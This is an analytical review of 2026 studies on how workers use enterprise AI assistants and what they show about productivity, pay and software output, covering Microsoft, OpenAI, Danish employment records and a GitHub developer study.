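Two 2026 studies describe what people use workplace assistants for, and both were produced by companies that sell the assistants. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), who wrote *AI in the Enterprise*, all work at Microsoft. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to large organisations. Three of its five researchers are OpenAI employees, and the other two are academics whom OpenAI paid as contractors. In both studies, software classified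 the messages so that researchers did not have to read them.

Microsoft's main sample contains 175,274 requests to Copilot Chat from one week in February 2026. Almost 60% were for information or improvements to existing content, and text editing alone made up nearly a quarter. Summaries, planning and meetings together accounted for about 7%. In the 66-firm trial, by contrast, people used Copilot most in Teams, mainly for meetings.

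Much of that difference probably comes from what each study included. Counts and colleagues covered only Copilot Chat, so their figures leave out features built into other programs, such as the one that summarises an email thread in Outlook. They also included people with the free version, whereas everyone with Copilot in the trial had a paid licence. The low share for meetings therefore doesn't show that workers had lost interest in meeting summaries.

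The popularity of editing suggests a limit to how widely the early laboratory results apply. Most participants in Noy and Zhang's experiment saved time by letting ChatGPT do the writing. Someone who asks Copilot to improve a finished paragraph has already spent the time writing it. The paragraph may get better, but the person is likely to save less time and could even take longer than without Copilot.

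OpenAI's study classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations, each sent about six months after the sender's organisation bought ChatGPT. In a typical week, more than half of active users asked for help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half with technical digital work. Many also used it to draft messages, do research, make plans or analyse data. These uses were common in every major industry, although finance workers were more likely to ask about financial and tax matters.

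Chat logs may make work in different jobs look more alike than it is. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared chat-log measures with a nationally representative survey of workers. They found that the chat-log measures tend to assign conversations to generic activities that span many occupations. For example, a claims handler's request for help with a letter refusing a claim may count as text editing rather than insurance work. The two company studies are therefore better evidence of what kind of help people want than of which parts of their jobs they use it for.

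Early-career workers sent eight or nine more ChatGPT messages a week than the average active user at the same organisation, while managers and executives sent fewer. Early-career workers may have sent more because they benefited most, as less experienced workers did in some trials, or because the first few answers were unhelpful. Chatterji and colleagues caution that the number of messages does not fully measure economic importance.

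The researchers also had no count of all the employees in each role, so they can't tell whether junior staff were more likely to use ChatGPT. The survey by Bick and colleagues does include people who don't use AI. In most of the occupations and tasks where some workers use it, fewer than half do, which fits the modest take-up in the randomised trials. People doing very similar work therefore make different choices about AI, so users and non-users in the same job may still be quite different people.

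### Companies that were already ahead

Companies also choose whether to buy an assistant, and those that do differ from the rest. Among US public companies, those that bought ChatGPT Enterprise had a median revenue of $2.3 billion in 2024, compared with $210 million for the others. Their median workforce was 2,934 people, compared with 424. They also tended to have invested more in research and in building up their organisations. Anyone comparing later profits could easily mistake the effects of these earlier advantages for an effect of AI.

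Among companies that bought ChatGPT, those that used it most had higher revenue per employee. But Chatterji and colleagues used revenue figures from before the companies had the product, so ChatGPT can't have caused the difference. The relationship was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for company size, industry and other characteristics.

In *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*, Forlini (2026) criticises the researchers for not examining revenue after adoption. The criticism is fair, but later revenue would not have settled the question without a good comparison group. The lack of a significant relationship with revenue also doesn't show that ChatGPT failed to pay off, because the revenue was measured before the companies started using it.

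The study does show that customers' use of the product grew a lot. The amount of text it generated for them rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose about fourfold among organisations that had bought the product by June 2025, so new customers do not explain all the growth. Some of the increase could reflect longer answers rather than more work, and nobody knows how much of the text people used.

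Growth in use also sped up in early 2026 among organisations that had adopted at very different times. The researchers infer that something affected customers generally, beyond the usual growth after adoption. A company that bought ChatGPT in late 2025 and compared its use before and after the new year might have credited its own training programme for faster growth that other customers also saw.

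### Pay and hours in Denmark

With employment records, researchers don't have to decide what an action or a message is worth. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their earnings and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that seemed well suited to chatbots, including office clerks, accountants and software developers. The surveys took place in late 2023 and 2024, so the results concern early chatbots rather than the agents of 2026.

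Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences and found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations. Their margins of error rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour in the standard 37-hour Danish week. Staff at HMRC, where a lottery decided who received a licence, reported a similar saving.

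Workers could have saved an hour without a detectable change in pay. The Danish records would have shown a rise if employers had passed on the whole 3% as higher pay, but passing on a tenth of it would have raised earnings by only 0.3%, too little to detect. Recorded hours are also a poor measure of time saved, because a salaried employee who finishes early usually has the same hours on record.

Workers' choice to use AI could bias these results too. If ambitious workers adopted chatbots sooner and were already heading for a pay rise, the comparison would overstate chatbots' effect on earnings. The true effect could then be a small loss even if the estimate is zero. But for the true effects on pay and hours to be large, in either direction, the bias would have to cancel both almost exactly.

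### More code, but few extra releases

Software development shows most clearly what happens between a faster task and a finished product, because developers' systems record each stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code. Quartz (2026) reports that the study combined public GitHub data with internal Microsoft records.

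The researchers used a matched event study, in which they paired each person who started using a tool with a similar person who hadn't and tracked how their output diverged. They measured coding activity by counting commits, which are sets of changes that a developer saves to a project. Autocomplete tools, which suggest the next lines of code, raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents, which change code on request, brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents, which can work through a task by themselves, brought it to 180%.

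The gains shrank sharply at later stages. The table combines the increase in commits with figures from MIT Sloan and the paper's results for four large app marketplaces.

| Stage | Change associated with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits | +180% |
| Projects | +50% |
| Software releases | +30% |
| New apps in the marketplaces | Moderate increase |
| Total use of apps in the marketplaces | No increase |

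For the latest tools alone, Quartz reports an even wider gap, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and at zero, extra AI work would be useless without more human work to go with it. A standard formula with an elasticity of 0.25 shows what the estimate implies:

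$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here $Y$ is finished output, $A$ is the work AI speeds up and $H$ is the work only people do. All three start at 1, and the equal weights are invented for illustration. If $A$ rises by 180% to 2.8 and $H$ stays the same, $Y$ only rises to 1.24. Even with unlimited $A$, $Y$ could not exceed 1.26. At that point, freeing people to review and test code would raise output much more than generating code faster.

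Developers chose when to adopt these tools, so the individual estimates may be too high. Matching can make two developers' histories similar, but one of them may have installed an agent because a big project was about to start. But such a project would probably have increased releases as well as commits, so it doesn't easily explain why the gains shrink from one stage to the next. Timing may explain part of the decline, since some of the extra code could end up in later releases.

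The autocomplete results are broadly in line with the randomised trials of GitHub Copilot by Cui and colleagues. The 40% increase in commits falls within those trials' plausible range of 6 to 46% for pull requests, though the two measures differ. The much larger increases with agents cannot be compared with those trials, which tested an assistant that only suggested code.

The shrinking gains also resemble those in the randomised trials outside programming. Alibaba's first assistant sped up one step of a chat far more than the chat as a whole. In the 66-firm trial, most of the time it took to complete a document was spent waiting, which faster writing can't shorten much.

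Office agents may run into the same limit. None of these studies cover Microsoft's Autopilot and Workspaces, which Spataro announced in November 2026, after the studies were done. Programmers can run automatic tests on much of the code an agent writes. A finance team that asks an agent for a board memo has no equivalent test for most of the text, so someone has to check the figures and decide whether the argument is sound. If agents produce several times as many memos, checking them could take up much of the time the agents save.
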